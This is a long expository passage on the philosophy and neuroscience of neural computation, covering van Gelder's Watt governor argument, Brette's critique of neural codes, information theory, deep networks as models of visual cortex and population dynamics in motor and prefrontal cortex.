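Even if we exclude rocks, we still have to decide whether a device that solves a real problem computes. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the example of the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep the flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel drives an upright spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, perhaps because someone has disconnected a loom, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. As it slows, the arms sink and open the valve again.

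Van Gelder's argument, as Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, reports it, goes roughly as follows:

1. A computing device could do the same job. It would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, move it, and start again.
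2. Such a device would contain representations, compute with them, work in repeated steps, and consist of separate modules. A device with one of these features usually has the others.
3. Watt's governor has none of them. The arm angle and the engine speed determine each other at every moment.
4. So a task that we can describe as a calculation may have a solution that involves no calculating.
5. Nervous system, body and environment also influence each other continuously, without passing messages back and forth.
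6. Cognition is therefore more like Watt's governor than like the computing device.

The fourth step is sound, and Brette uses the governor to make the same point about algorithms. The third step is more doubtful, and Bechtel disputes the part about representation. Both he and van Gelder take a representation to be something that stands in for something else, so that a system can behave appropriately towards that other thing. Bechtel adds that something must use the representation. In the governor, the arm angle stands in for the speed of the flywheel, and the valve mechanism uses the angle.

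Van Gelder pointed out that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the word is unnecessary because the device is so simple that everyone sees the connection. The flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added arms to turn the speed into an angle, which can. Van Gelder also said that correlation alone does not make the angle represent the speed. Bechtel agrees, so he brings in the user.

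Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms properly correlates with the engine's speed, because the arms lag whenever the speed changes. On Bechtel's view, the arms slightly misrepresent the speed during the lag, and the ability to misrepresent is part of what makes something a representation. He borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation alarm that still represents radiation leaks even though it has only ever given false alarms.

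Van Gelder's deepest objection was that representation is too crude an idea for two quantities that constantly affect each other. Bechtel sees no reason why a thing cannot stand in for something it also affects. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), an admirer of van Gelder's argument wrote that Bechtel may have convinced them on one point, though they would not say they had stopped liking the argument.

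Bechtel seems to have the better argument, but it makes representation commonplace. If the governor has representations, then so does a thermostat, and finding them in the brain is no great discovery. The equations that link arm angle and engine speed also predict everything the engine does without mentioning representation, but they don't explain why the arms are there.

On Bechtel's account, the governor represents without working in steps, which also undermines the argument's second step. Whether the governor computes then depends on what computing requires. Maley's definition requires representations but no program, so under it the governor looks like a very simple analog computer. In Brette's view, however, the governor runs no algorithm.

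The last two steps rest on an analogy with the governor, which is an easy case because the flywheel is always there to push on the arms. Someone planning next summer's holiday, by contrast, is thinking about places and events that are not present. Bechtel cites other philosophers who call such tasks "representation hungry". He doesn't try to settle whether they are right, but he credits van Gelder's side with making researchers ask, case by case, whether explaining a behaviour requires elaborate representations.

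### Computing as the job of a mechanism

Piccinini's mechanistic account is meant to exclude rocks without relying on representation. A functional mechanism, such as a heart or a clock, is a set of organised parts that have jobs to do. Such a mechanism computes if its job is to process what Piccinini calls vehicles, such as the voltages in a chip, according to rules that depend on differences between portions of those vehicles. The rules must also be medium-independent, meaning they could apply just as well to a different physical material.

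Beads, gears or voltages can all carry the one in addition, so a simulated calculator still adds. Digestion needs particular chemicals, so a pattern of voltages that imitated it would not break down any food. Simulating a hurricane likewise produces no rain.

Piccinini's account excludes planets and rocks because their parts have no function, and stomachs because their function depends on the material. It would also exclude a device that scrambled its signals at random, because the device would follow no rule. The account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, a purely causal definition implies that it has correctly computed some other mathematical function. On Piccinini's account it has failed to compute the sum, as its owner would say.

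All this depends on what a system's function is, which can be hard to pin down. A box of gas in a laboratory does not compute, but an identical box built and sold as a device for dividing by three presumably would. That sounds odd, but two identical stones can differ in the same way if only one is a paperweight. Nobody built the brain for a purpose, so its functions need another source, and the usual answer is natural selection. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping is why animals have hearts. Brette's objection to calling evolution a programmer does not apply here, since a part can have a function without anyone having written instructions for it.

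The governor is still hard to classify. It controls steam, so any electronic replacement would need a valve, but an electrical speed sensor could replace the arms. Brains also have to act through something physical, the muscles, so the test has to apply to the signals between input and output.

Piccinini thinks neurons clearly compute. In a discussion under his post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), he says that neural computations follow rules that depend on features such as the frequency and timing of the signals. Those features are medium-independent, since a lamp could flash or a drum could beat with the same frequency and timing as a neuron's signals.

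### Neither digital nor analog

Piccinini and Bahar (2013), in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, argue that neural computation is typically neither digital nor analog but *sui generis*, a kind of its own. Digital computation needs strings of digits, which are separate states that the machine can distinguish unambiguously and whose position matters, as in 37 and 73. Analog computation needs signals that vary continuously. A train of spikes consists of separate events, so it isn't a continuous signal. It isn't a string of digits either, because its rate can vary by degrees and the spikes don't have numbered positions as digits do.

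If so, von Neumann was misled by the all-or-nothing spike, which made the nervous system look digital to him. Piccinini and Bahar also infer that neural computation needs its own mathematics, because neither the theory of digital computation nor that of analog computation fits it. In a later post, *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation*, Piccinini writes that he knows of no refutation and that informed writers more or less agree that neural computation is in general not digital.

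The case against "digital" is stronger than the case against "analog", which depends partly on definitions. Maley calls a device analog if it represents a quantity by the size of something else. A firing rate that rises with the brightness of a light would qualify, even though each spike is separate. Piccinini and Bahar's claim is also about typical signals, and many cells in the retina are exceptions because they use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

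Navneet Chopra, a reader of the 2021 post, asked why anyone should impose the terms of computer science on a biological process. Chopra also complained that calling the process "sui generis" doesn't explain what it is. Piccinini can answer the first point, because neurons, like calculators but unlike stomachs, would follow medium-independent rules. The second is harder for him to answer, because his definition specifies which features of the signals matter but doesn't supply the new mathematics.

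### Six hard cases

Definitions of computation can disagree about whether a slide rule computes. Its scales are logarithmic, so the mark for 2 is about 0.30 of the way along and the mark for 3 about 0.48. To multiply them, the user lays one length after the other and reads the number at 0.78, which is 6. The lengths represent numbers and the result can be wrong, but the instrument itself does not operate in steps.

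The table applies five tests to the slide rule and five other cases. On the semantic account, only processing representations counts as computing. Several entries are inferred from the definitions because the sources do not discuss every case.

| Case | Simple mapping | Causal (Chalmers) | Semantic | Mechanistic (Piccinini) | Runs an algorithm? (Brette) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrown ball | Computes almost anything | Computes something trivial | No, it represents nothing | No, its parts have no function | No |
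| Governor | Computes almost anything with the right inputs and outputs | Computes something simple | Yes if Bechtel is right, no if van Gelder is | Unclear | No |
| Slide rule | Same as the governor | Computes something simple | Yes, lengths stand for numbers | Yes, at least together with its user | No, though its user may follow one |
| Laptop | Yes, but no more than a wall does | Yes, the programs it is running | Yes | Yes, digitally | Yes |
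| Neuron | Same as the governor | Yes, whatever matches its causal structure | Only if its signals stand for something | Yes, by the rate and timing of spikes | Not in the Hodgkin-Huxley model |
| Brain | Same as the governor | Yes, many computations at once | Only if its activity represents | Yes, in a way of its own | Unproven, though a person can follow one |

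## Neural circuits as transformers of information

On the semantic account of computation, a brain computes only if its activity stands for something. Most neuroscientists assume that it does, and describe a neural circuit as a chain of stages, each of which receives signals about the world, transforms them and passes them on. Researchers have worked out this view most fully for vision, so vision is a good place to examine it.

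### From light to a choice

Suppose a monkey has learned to look left when a picture contains a face and right when it doesn't. Light from the picture lands on the photoreceptors of the retina and changes the voltage across each cell's membrane. Photoreceptors don't fire spikes. Their signals pass through a thin network of other cells to the ganglion cells, which do fire spikes and whose axons make up the optic nerve. A typical ganglion cell fires most when a small spot in its part of the picture is brighter or darker than its surroundings, depending on the cell. Uniform lighting hardly affects it, so the optic nerve carries a lot of information about local contrast and little about overall brightness.

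The spikes travel through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Many neurons there respond to edges. Neurons in later areas, such as V4, respond to curves and simple shapes. In the inferotemporal cortex, low on the side of the brain, some neurons respond to whole objects such as faces, often regardless of their exact position or size. The first spikes arrive there about a tenth of a second after the picture appears. Circuits that control the eyes then turn this activity into a movement to the left or right, a step neuroscientists call the readout.

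David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered the response to edges after they began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats in 1958. Spots of light, which strongly activate cells in the retina, had almost no effect on these neurons. Then one cell fired vigorously as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their projector. The cell was responding to the faint moving shadow of the edge of the glass, not to the dot, and only when the edge was at a particular angle.

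By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had described two types of cell. A simple cell fires for a bar or edge at one angle in one place. A complex cell also needs the right angle, but the bar can shift a little. They suggested how wiring could produce both. If a simple cell gets its input from several relay cells whose spots lie in a row, only a bar along that row will excite them all. If a complex cell gets its input from simple cells that share an angle but cover neighbouring places, any of them can set it off. The first arrangement is roughly the AND of McCulloch and Pitts, and the second is roughly their OR. Later models of vision repeat these two steps stage after stage.

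### Tuning, encoding and decoding

The cells Hubel and Wiesel studied are tuned to orientation. A tuning curve plots a neuron's average response against one feature of the stimulus while the experimenter holds everything else constant. An imaginary V1 cell might fire 40 spikes a second for a vertical bar, 20 for a bar tilted 20 degrees to either side, and 2 for a horizontal one.

Encoding is the step from stimulus to response. An encoding model gives the probability of each response when a given bar is on the screen. Decoding estimates the stimulus from the response. If the imaginary cell fires 20 spikes a second, the bar leans by 20 degrees, but it could lean left or right. A second cell that fires most for bars leaning right would show which, and this is why decoders usually work with many neurons at once.

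In the laboratory, a decoder is a statistical program. The experimenter trains it on examples for which the stimulus is known, then tests it on new ones. Much of the dispute is about whether anything in the brain can also be called a decoder.

### What an observer learns from a spike

A tuning curve gives averages, so it doesn't show how much anyone could learn from a single response. For that, neuroscientists borrow a measure from the engineer Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured uncertainty in bits. If the possible stimuli have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

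H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely stimuli give 1 bit, like a fair coin, and a stimulus that is certain gives 0. The mutual information between the stimulus S and the response R is the average drop in uncertainty about the stimulus once an observer knows the response:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.8 when stimulus A appears and 0.2 when stimulus B appears. If A and B are equally likely, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which one appeared. A spike raises the probability of A to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. Either way, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the response gives the observer about 0.28 bits of information.

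Now suppose the experimenter shows A 80% of the time and changes nothing else.

| | A and B equally common | A appears 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the response | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Probability of A after a spike | 80% | 94% |
| Probability of A after silence | 20% | 50% |
| Average uncertainty afterwards | 0.72 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0.18 bits |

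A spike now makes the observer almost sure of A, but silence leaves A and B equally likely, so the observer is then less certain than at the start. On average, the information has fallen by about a third, even though the neuron has not changed, because mutual information depends on both the neuron and the experimenter's set of stimuli.

Shannon's theory also implies that a stage that gets all its information from the previous stage can lose information about a picture but can't add any. The optic nerve must therefore already carry whatever information the inferotemporal cortex later has about that particular picture. The stages in between change the form of this information. When a face moves slightly, different fibres of the optic nerve become active, and no simple weighted sum of their signals will separate faces from everything else. A weighted sum over a few hundred inferotemporal neurons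 does this quite well. On the information-transformation view, the purpose of the intermediate stages is to make this change in form.

### Brette's case against neural codes

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argued that neuroscientists read far too much into findings like these. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article in 2019 with 27 commentaries and a reply. According to one commentary, Barack and Jaegle's *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (2019), Brette thinks coding requires neural activity to correspond to something, represent it, and play the causal role that the coding account gives it. Brette accepts that neural activity corresponds to things in the world but denies that it represents them or plays that causal role.

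Part of Brette's case against representation is that the experimenter knows things that can't be recovered from the spike count alone. The imaginary V1 cell fires 20 spikes a second for a bar tilted 20 degrees, but it might fire just as much for a fainter vertical bar. The experimenter can work out the angle only because she has kept the contrast fixed. The calculation in bits has the same weakness, since it depends on how often she chose to show each stimulus. In *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentaries, Brette (2019) adds that V1 responses also vary with the animal's task.

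Even if a neural code were perfectly reliable, the rest of the brain would still need a way to learn what the spikes mean. Someone who hears Morse code without a table of letters, and who has never met the sender, can't find out what the messages are about. The experimenter sees both the bar and the spikes, but the rest of the brain receives only the spikes. Brette thinks that perceptual systems must instead get their information from relations between sensory signals and the animal's own actions, such as how a sound changes at each ear when the head turns. A spike count is a single number, so it has no structure that could represent a relation.

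Brette's first argument against the causal part is that a firing rate is an average someone calculates, whereas neurons react to individual spikes at particular moments. The idea of a code also implies a one-way sequence from stimulus to code to decoder to action, but the brain and its surroundings affect each other all the time, like the governor and the steam engine. Brette calls this a bureaucratic model of the brain, in which one official looks at an image, fills in the form marked "orientation" and sends it on, and another official reads it at some unspecified time. It is unclear what the first official should write when the image contains no bar.

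Ambiguity is a serious problem for the many claims about single neurons, but less so for claims about groups. If other neurons vary with contrast, a later stage can take contrast into account, just as a second cell settled which way the bar leaned. Brette argues that population responses are no better than individual ones. He is right about the problem of meaning, since a thousand untranslated messages are as obscure as one, but he doesn't seem right about ambiguity.

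### The commentators' replies

Some commentators agreed with Brette but thought his point was not new. In *Codes, communication and cognition*, Harnad (2019) accepted that a neural code that had to be deciphered would require a little person in the head to do it, but he wrote that Brette was "preaching to the converted" because Turing had already shown the way. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), from DeepMind, was also sympathetic to Brette, but for different reasons.

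The psychologist Charles Gallistel defended the idea of neural codes outright in *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations* (2019). He argued that many messages from the world concern quantities such as distances, directions and durations, and that nobody can study how neural tissue processes these numbers without first asking how it encodes them. For example, an animal that navigates by the sun and flies on a compass course of 200 degrees when the sun is at 150 has to keep the sun 50 degrees to one side, so its brain must subtract one angle from the other. Gallistel thinks the structure of the brain fixes the set of possible messages, which would also answer the worry that experimenters choose that set.

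Brette replied that the evidence in this example is all behavioural. The animal flies as if it had subtracted two angles, which leaves open whether any neurons encode either angle. That was a fair objection in 2019, but in 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues reported that flies have one group of neurons whose activity follows the direction the fly is trying to keep, and another that combines this direction with the fly's current heading and steers the fly. Activating the first group artificially made flies turn towards directions the researchers had chosen. This is neural evidence for something close to the comparison Gallistel described.

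In *Neural codes*, Simon Schultz and Giuseppe Gava argued more broadly that brains process information and that no one can ultimately understand them without information theory, though finding the codes is only a first step. One awkward example for them was the cells that set the heart's rhythm, which fire faster the faster a person runs. An experimenter could decode running speed from these cells, but few people would say that the heart encodes it. Schultz and Gava said that this would not be a "reasonable coding analysis" because it picks the wrong variables. Brette objected that they never explain what makes an analysis reasonable. He has a point, because they define a neural code generally as the rules that map events in the world onto neural activity, and that definition doesn't exclude the heart.

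Barack and Jaegle defended analyzing the brain by its parts against Brette, who had argued that only the whole organism has functions because only the organism has goals. They replied that biologists routinely assign functions to parts such as the heart and kidneys, even if those functions serve the animal's goals. They also saw no conflict between neural codes and circular causation, because each link in a loop can run in one direction, from an encoding neuron to a decoding one, while the loop as a whole feeds back on itself.

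Brette responded with the example of three gears that all touch each other. Any two would turn, but the three together jam, and studying one pair in isolation will never reveal why. The example shows that local analysis isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't refute Barack and Jaegle. Touching gears turn in opposite directions, so if the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise, and the third would have to turn both ways at once. The jam follows entirely from the rule for pairs and a diagram of which gears touch. Similarly, a neuroscientist may describe one link at a time as long as she then puts the links together.

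*From mental representations to neural codes* (Gauthier, Loula and colleagues, 2019) proposed to check the search for representations by requiring them to fit data at several levels, from behaviour to neural activity. The most damaging example in Brette's reply was the history of research on the lateral superior olive, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. People locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness between the two ears, so researchers expected to find neurons that calculate it. They found cells in this cluster whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with the difference, and the textbook account stood for decades. In 2018 Tom Franken and colleagues discovered that experimenters had mostly been recording from the wrong cells. The principal cells, which send the output to other regions, fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side.

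The wrong cells had looked convincing because their responses matched the expected code. Researchers corrected the mistake with more careful recordings but kept the old vocabulary. The title of their paper still calls the cluster the brainstem's "interaural sound level detector".

Brette does accept coding in a narrow area. He agrees that questions about noise and redundancy make sense where a physical signal has to become a biological one, as in a photoreceptor, or pass through a bottleneck like the optic nerve. Simon Laughlin's 1981 work on flies, which Brette cites, is a successful example. Laughlin measured how often different levels of contrast occur in natural scenes and worked out which response curve would use a neuron's limited range most efficiently. The curve should be steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare. Recordings from a neuron in the fly's eye closely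 matched this prediction. Because the stimulus frequencies came from the fly's surroundings instead of an experimenter's schedule, the calculation of bits is much less arbitrary.

### Networks that predict visual cortex

Engineers can now train the hand detector that nobody in Marr's day could program. Deep convolutional networks learn to name the objects in photographs. They pass each image through many layers that alternate between detecting patterns and tolerating small shifts in the patterns' positions, much as in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme. Researchers can therefore ask whether a system that can recognize objects resembles the brain internally.

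In the usual test, researchers show the same photographs to a monkey and to a trained network. For each recorded neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the network's units to the neuron's responses to some of the photographs, then use it to predict the responses to the others. A neuron's response to the same photograph varies between showings, so they score the predictions only on the explainable variance, which is the variation across photographs that repeats from one showing to the next. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues predicted just under half of this variance in inferotemporal cortex, using a network they had trained to recognise objects rather than to imitate neurons. The network's top layer gave the best predictions there, while a middle layer did best for V4, which comes earlier in the visual pathway.

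Later work strengthened this result in some ways but also exposed a limit. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that activated many sites in monkeys' V4 more strongly than ordinary photographs had. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from mice watching natural videos, and it also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which were absent from its training data. This partly answers Brette's complaint that a neural code holds only for the stimuli in the experiment. But a 2025 study of more than 600 networks by Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found that larger networks matched human behaviour increasingly well, while their match to neural activity levelled off.

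A model can predict brain activity well without working the way the brain does. The weighted sum gives the researcher a lot of freedom. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks in 2024 and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well. Because the two combine information across an image in quite different ways, they can't both work the way the cortex does. Aran Nayebi, who builds such models at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in Brain Inspired's *BI 209 Aran Nayebi* (2025) how someone could fit a transformer to recordings from the retina and get excellent predictions without checking whether anything inside it matches the retina's cell types. He adds that two brains of the same species also differ, so a model's imperfect score may partly reflect ordinary variation between individuals.

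Artificial neural networks can identify objects from pixels through a chain of simple stages, and training them for this task alone produces intermediate stages that resemble those in the cortex. This makes the view of neural circuits as transformers of information more plausible for the first fraction of a second of vision.

### Decoding speech

Decoders have had their most impressive successes in brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn neural activity into commands for a machine. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man whose speech had become almost impossible to understand because of the disease ALS. He had 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls the muscles of speech. As he tried to talk, a neural network estimated which speech sounds he was attempting, and language models assembled the sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The system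 got 97.5% of the words right, and he held conversations at about 32 words a minute. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, getting up to 74% of the words right with an equally large vocabulary.

This would be impossible if the activity had no reliable relation to speech. But some of the accuracy comes from the language models, which rule out unlikely sequences of words using knowledge that did not come from the recorded activity. The device also needs a task that its designers have set up in advance. *Brain-computer interface paradigms and neural coding*, a review from 2024, states that in these systems there is no neural coding without such a task, which is very close to Brette's own view. Engineers chose speech sounds as the decoder's categories, and the cortex may organise the movements that produce them in some other way.

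According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), calling neural activity a representation implies both that the information is present and that downstream neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour. *Time Is of the Essence* likewise reserves "code" in the strong sense for activity that causally drives the brain's own processing. The earlier discussion of the heart lacked this standard, though the heart isn't an entirely clear case even with it, since a faster heartbeat does help the runner.

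Researchers can test whether the brain uses the information in neural activity by changing that activity and watching what the animal does. In 1990, Daniel Salzman and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting. When they passed a tiny current through a spot in the visual cortex where the neurons were tuned to one direction, the monkeys chose that direction more often. In 2006, Arash Afraz and colleagues stimulated spots in the inferotemporal cortex where neurons responded to faces, and monkeys became more likely to report a face in a noisy picture.

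When commentators raised similar evidence, Brette answered that nobody doubts that neural activity has effects. These two experiments show more than that, because tuning curves measured beforehand correctly predicted which way the monkeys' judgements would shift. The correlation was therefore relevant to those judgements and not only to an observer. It is harder to find out how later neurons use the activity. The current excites many cells at once in a pattern that the brain would not produce by itself, and the result would be the same whether those neurons average firing rates or depend on the timing of individual spikes.

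## Neural populations as dynamical systems

The stimulation experiments showed that activity in visual cortex influences a monkey's judgements, but they did not show how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next. Researchers studying movement ran into this problem early. They spent decades trying to find out what neurons in motor cortex, the strip that sends signals towards the muscles, are tuned to. According to *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), they never agreed on whether the neurons represent features of the movement, such as the hand's velocity, or drive the muscles more directly.

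Vyas and colleagues ask what rules produce changes in neural activity. They treat a neural population (a group of neurons studied together) as a dynamical system, like a pendulum or Watt's governor. They call this approach "computation through dynamics".

### State space and attractors

Suppose an experimenter counts the spikes of three neurons for 10 milliseconds and gets 1, 2 and 0. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in state space, which has one axis per neuron. As the counts change from one 10-millisecond window to the next, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. A recording of 100 neurons needs 100 axes, which nobody can picture, but the mathematics is the same.

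For a pendulum, the two axes are position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving in either direction. Someone who knows both can predict the whole swing, unless an input, such as a push from a finger, changes it. Similarly, the dynamics of a neural population are the rules by which its present activity and inputs determine its activity a moment later.

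An attractor is a state towards which activity settles from nearby states, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield used attractors to model memory. Each memory in his model is an attractor, so part of a memory puts the network near the matching attractor, and the dynamics restore the rest. An attractor can also be a line of states, like the bottom of a level gutter, where a marble rolls down from either side but stays wherever it is placed along the length. If the line closes into a ring, it can store a compass direction, and the neurons that follow a fly's heading seem to work this way.

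Neurons that share connections and inputs tend to rise and fall together, so the point usually visits only a small part of state space. It stays near a surface called a manifold, which may bend, like a curled sheet of paper in a room. Researchers mostly use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which activity varies. It picks the direction with the most variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Vyas and colleagues say that in many brain areas ten or twenty such directions can capture about 95% of the variance in the activity of 100 neurons.

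### A network of two neurons

A common equation for a network of this kind is

τ dx/dt = −x + Wx + u

Here x is the list of activities, one number per neuron, and dx/dt is the rate at which they change. The term −x is a leak, which makes a neuron's activity die away when it receives no input. W is a table of connection strengths, so Wx is what each neuron receives from the network, and u is what each receives from outside. The time constant τ sets how quickly activity changes. If τ is 100 milliseconds, an isolated neuron loses 63% of its activity in that time.

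Now take two neurons. Each excites itself with strength 0.5 and inhibits the other with strength −0.5:

τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + u₁

τ dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂

Zero stands for a neuron's resting rate, so activity can be negative. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a rule for the difference between the two activities, and adding them gives a rule for the sum:

τ d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = u₁ − u₂

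τ d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = −(x₁ + x₂) + u₁ + u₂

The rule for the difference has no leak, because the connections put back exactly as much as leaks away. The sum still leaks. If the first neuron receives an input of 1 for 100 milliseconds and nothing afterwards, the network goes through these states:

| Time | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
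| 50 ms | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 100 ms (input ends) | 0.82 | −0.18 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 200 ms | 0.62 | −0.38 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 600 ms | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.00 |

The difference climbs to 1 and stays there, while the sum reaches 0.63 and decays. If the second neuron then receives an input of 1 for 50 milliseconds, the difference drops to 0.5. Equal inputs to both neurons leave no lasting trace. If input to the first neuron is evidence for "left" and input to the second is evidence for "right", the difference is a running total of the evidence. The same two neurons add up the evidence and store it, without a separate memory. In state space, the states the network can hold form a line attractor, on which one neuron's activity is the negative of the other's.

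Something similar happens when the eyes move. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *What is Computation's Role in Neuroscience?* (2020), the neurobiologist William Newsome explains that certain neurons fire a short burst to move the eyes to a new position. The eyes stay there after the burst ends, so some circuit must add up the burst and hold the result.

The two-neuron network works only because its connections have exactly the right strengths. With self-connections of 0.45, the difference fades with a time constant of two seconds. With 0.55, it grows without limit, which is impossible in real neurons. A brain could avoid this by using a few separate attractors instead of a line, but it would then store only which option is ahead, not by how much. Vyas and colleagues cite evidence for such attractors from a 2019 experiment by Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues on mice waiting to make one of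 two movements. Activity in a frontal motor area moved towards one of two stable points. When the researchers disturbed the activity with light, it usually returned to the same point. Sometimes it moved to the other point instead, and the mouse made the wrong movement.

### Rotations in motor cortex

The best-known application of these ideas is *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), by the neuroscientists Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues. Four monkeys learned to reach for targets on a screen. Each time, they saw the target and then waited for a signal before moving. The researchers recorded 469 neurons one at a time, and made another 364 recordings with electrode arrays implanted in two of the monkeys. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, and some reaches curved around barriers.

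Many neurons' firing rates rose and fell several times during one reach, and the reach a neuron preferred during the wait did not reliably predict the one it preferred during the movement. But the population followed a simple pattern. Churchland and colleagues kept the six largest principal components and looked within them for the plane with the strongest rotation. In that plane, the population's state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, even reaches in opposite directions, and stopped after one to one and a half turns. The plane captured 28% of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together captured 50 to 70%.

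On this account, a monkey preparing to reach does something like lifting a pendulum before letting it go. Neural activity during the wait sets the starting point, which determines the size and timing of the rotation, and the dynamics then govern how the activity evolves. The reaches were not rhythmic, but rotations can still generate the muscle activity behind them. For one data set, Churchland and colleagues added a fast oscillation of 2.8 cycles a second to a slow one of 0.3, changing only their sizes and starting phases from reach to reach. Across the data sets, such sums matched the recorded activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Most theories of motor cortex implied that activity should unfold faster during fast reaches, but the recordings agreed with this model, which implies that the rotations should be larger, not quicker.

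The pendulum comparison doesn't explain why the arm stays still while motor cortex prepares a movement. The two-neuron network suggests an answer. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of the two activities. When the neurons are at 0.5 and −0.5, the muscle receives 0, although a circuit that responds to the difference receives 1. In 2014 Matthew Kaufman and colleagues found evidence of such an arrangement in motor cortex. Activity during preparation lay mostly in directions that cancel out at the output, while activity during movement lay more in directions that do not.

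Critics have pointed out that rotations can appear for other reasons. If two neurons produce the same wave of activity a quarter of a cycle apart, a plot of one against the other is a circle, whatever made them fire. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, each with a different delay, and got rotations. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) that neurons that simply fire in sequence can look like a rotating system. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes that the rotations come from waves of activity crossing the cortex.

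Defenders have good answers to the charge that the rotations are an artefact. Michaels and colleagues could distinguish the rotations in real recordings from those in their simulation by shuffling each neuron's responses among the kinds of reach. The rotations in the recordings depended on how activity differed between reaches. Vyas and colleagues reply to Lebedev that the activity of real neurons often peaks more than once, or at different times for different reaches, which a fixed sequence does not explain. Complicated responses also don't always produce rotations. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, found rotations in motor cortex but not in a neighbouring area whose neurons respond in equally complicated ways.

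It is harder to show that motor cortex generates the rotations by itself. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reports rotations in a brain area that receives signals from the body and in the movement of the limb, so a feedback loop through the arm could produce them. Churchland and colleagues had noted that feedback from the arm cannot explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of the rotations, because the hand has not yet moved, but they left open whether the loop that produces them includes the spinal cord or deeper parts of the brain. In 2020 Britton Sauerbrei and colleagues found that motor cortex in mice needs continuous input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to produce a skilled reach.

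Rotations also do not accompany every movement. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues found no such dynamics when monkeys grasped objects (*Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, 2020). Yin, Guan and colleagues studied people who moved a cursor with their brain activity, and found that the dynamics in effect paused during long movements (*Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, 2026). So the pattern in reaching is real, but activity in motor cortex does not simply unfold from its starting state without further influence.

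### Choosing by colour or by motion

Rotations help to explain how activity produces a movement. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used the same tools to study a decision. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots for three quarters of a second. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets, so the same dots could call for opposite answers.

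The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 mixed signals from small groups of neurons in and around a frontal brain area that helps control eye movements. They made most of the recordings on different days, so the "population" is a composite that shows the average course of a decision better than that of any single decision. They used the first 12 principal components to extract four axes along which activity varied with the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the cue.

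In monkey A, irrelevant information seemed to reach the area that decides, contrary to a popular theory that the brain blocks it beforehand. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it was supposed to report. Yet the irrelevant motion hardly affected the monkey's choice.

To find out how this could work, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on the task. The training specified the correct answers but not how to reach them. The trained network had two line attractors, one for each cue, and each line had a stable point at either end, one for each choice. A pulse of evidence pushed the network's state off the line, and the state then slid back. If the evidence was relevant, the slide carried the state further along the line towards one choice. If the evidence was irrelevant, the slide undid any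 movement along the line that the pulse had caused.

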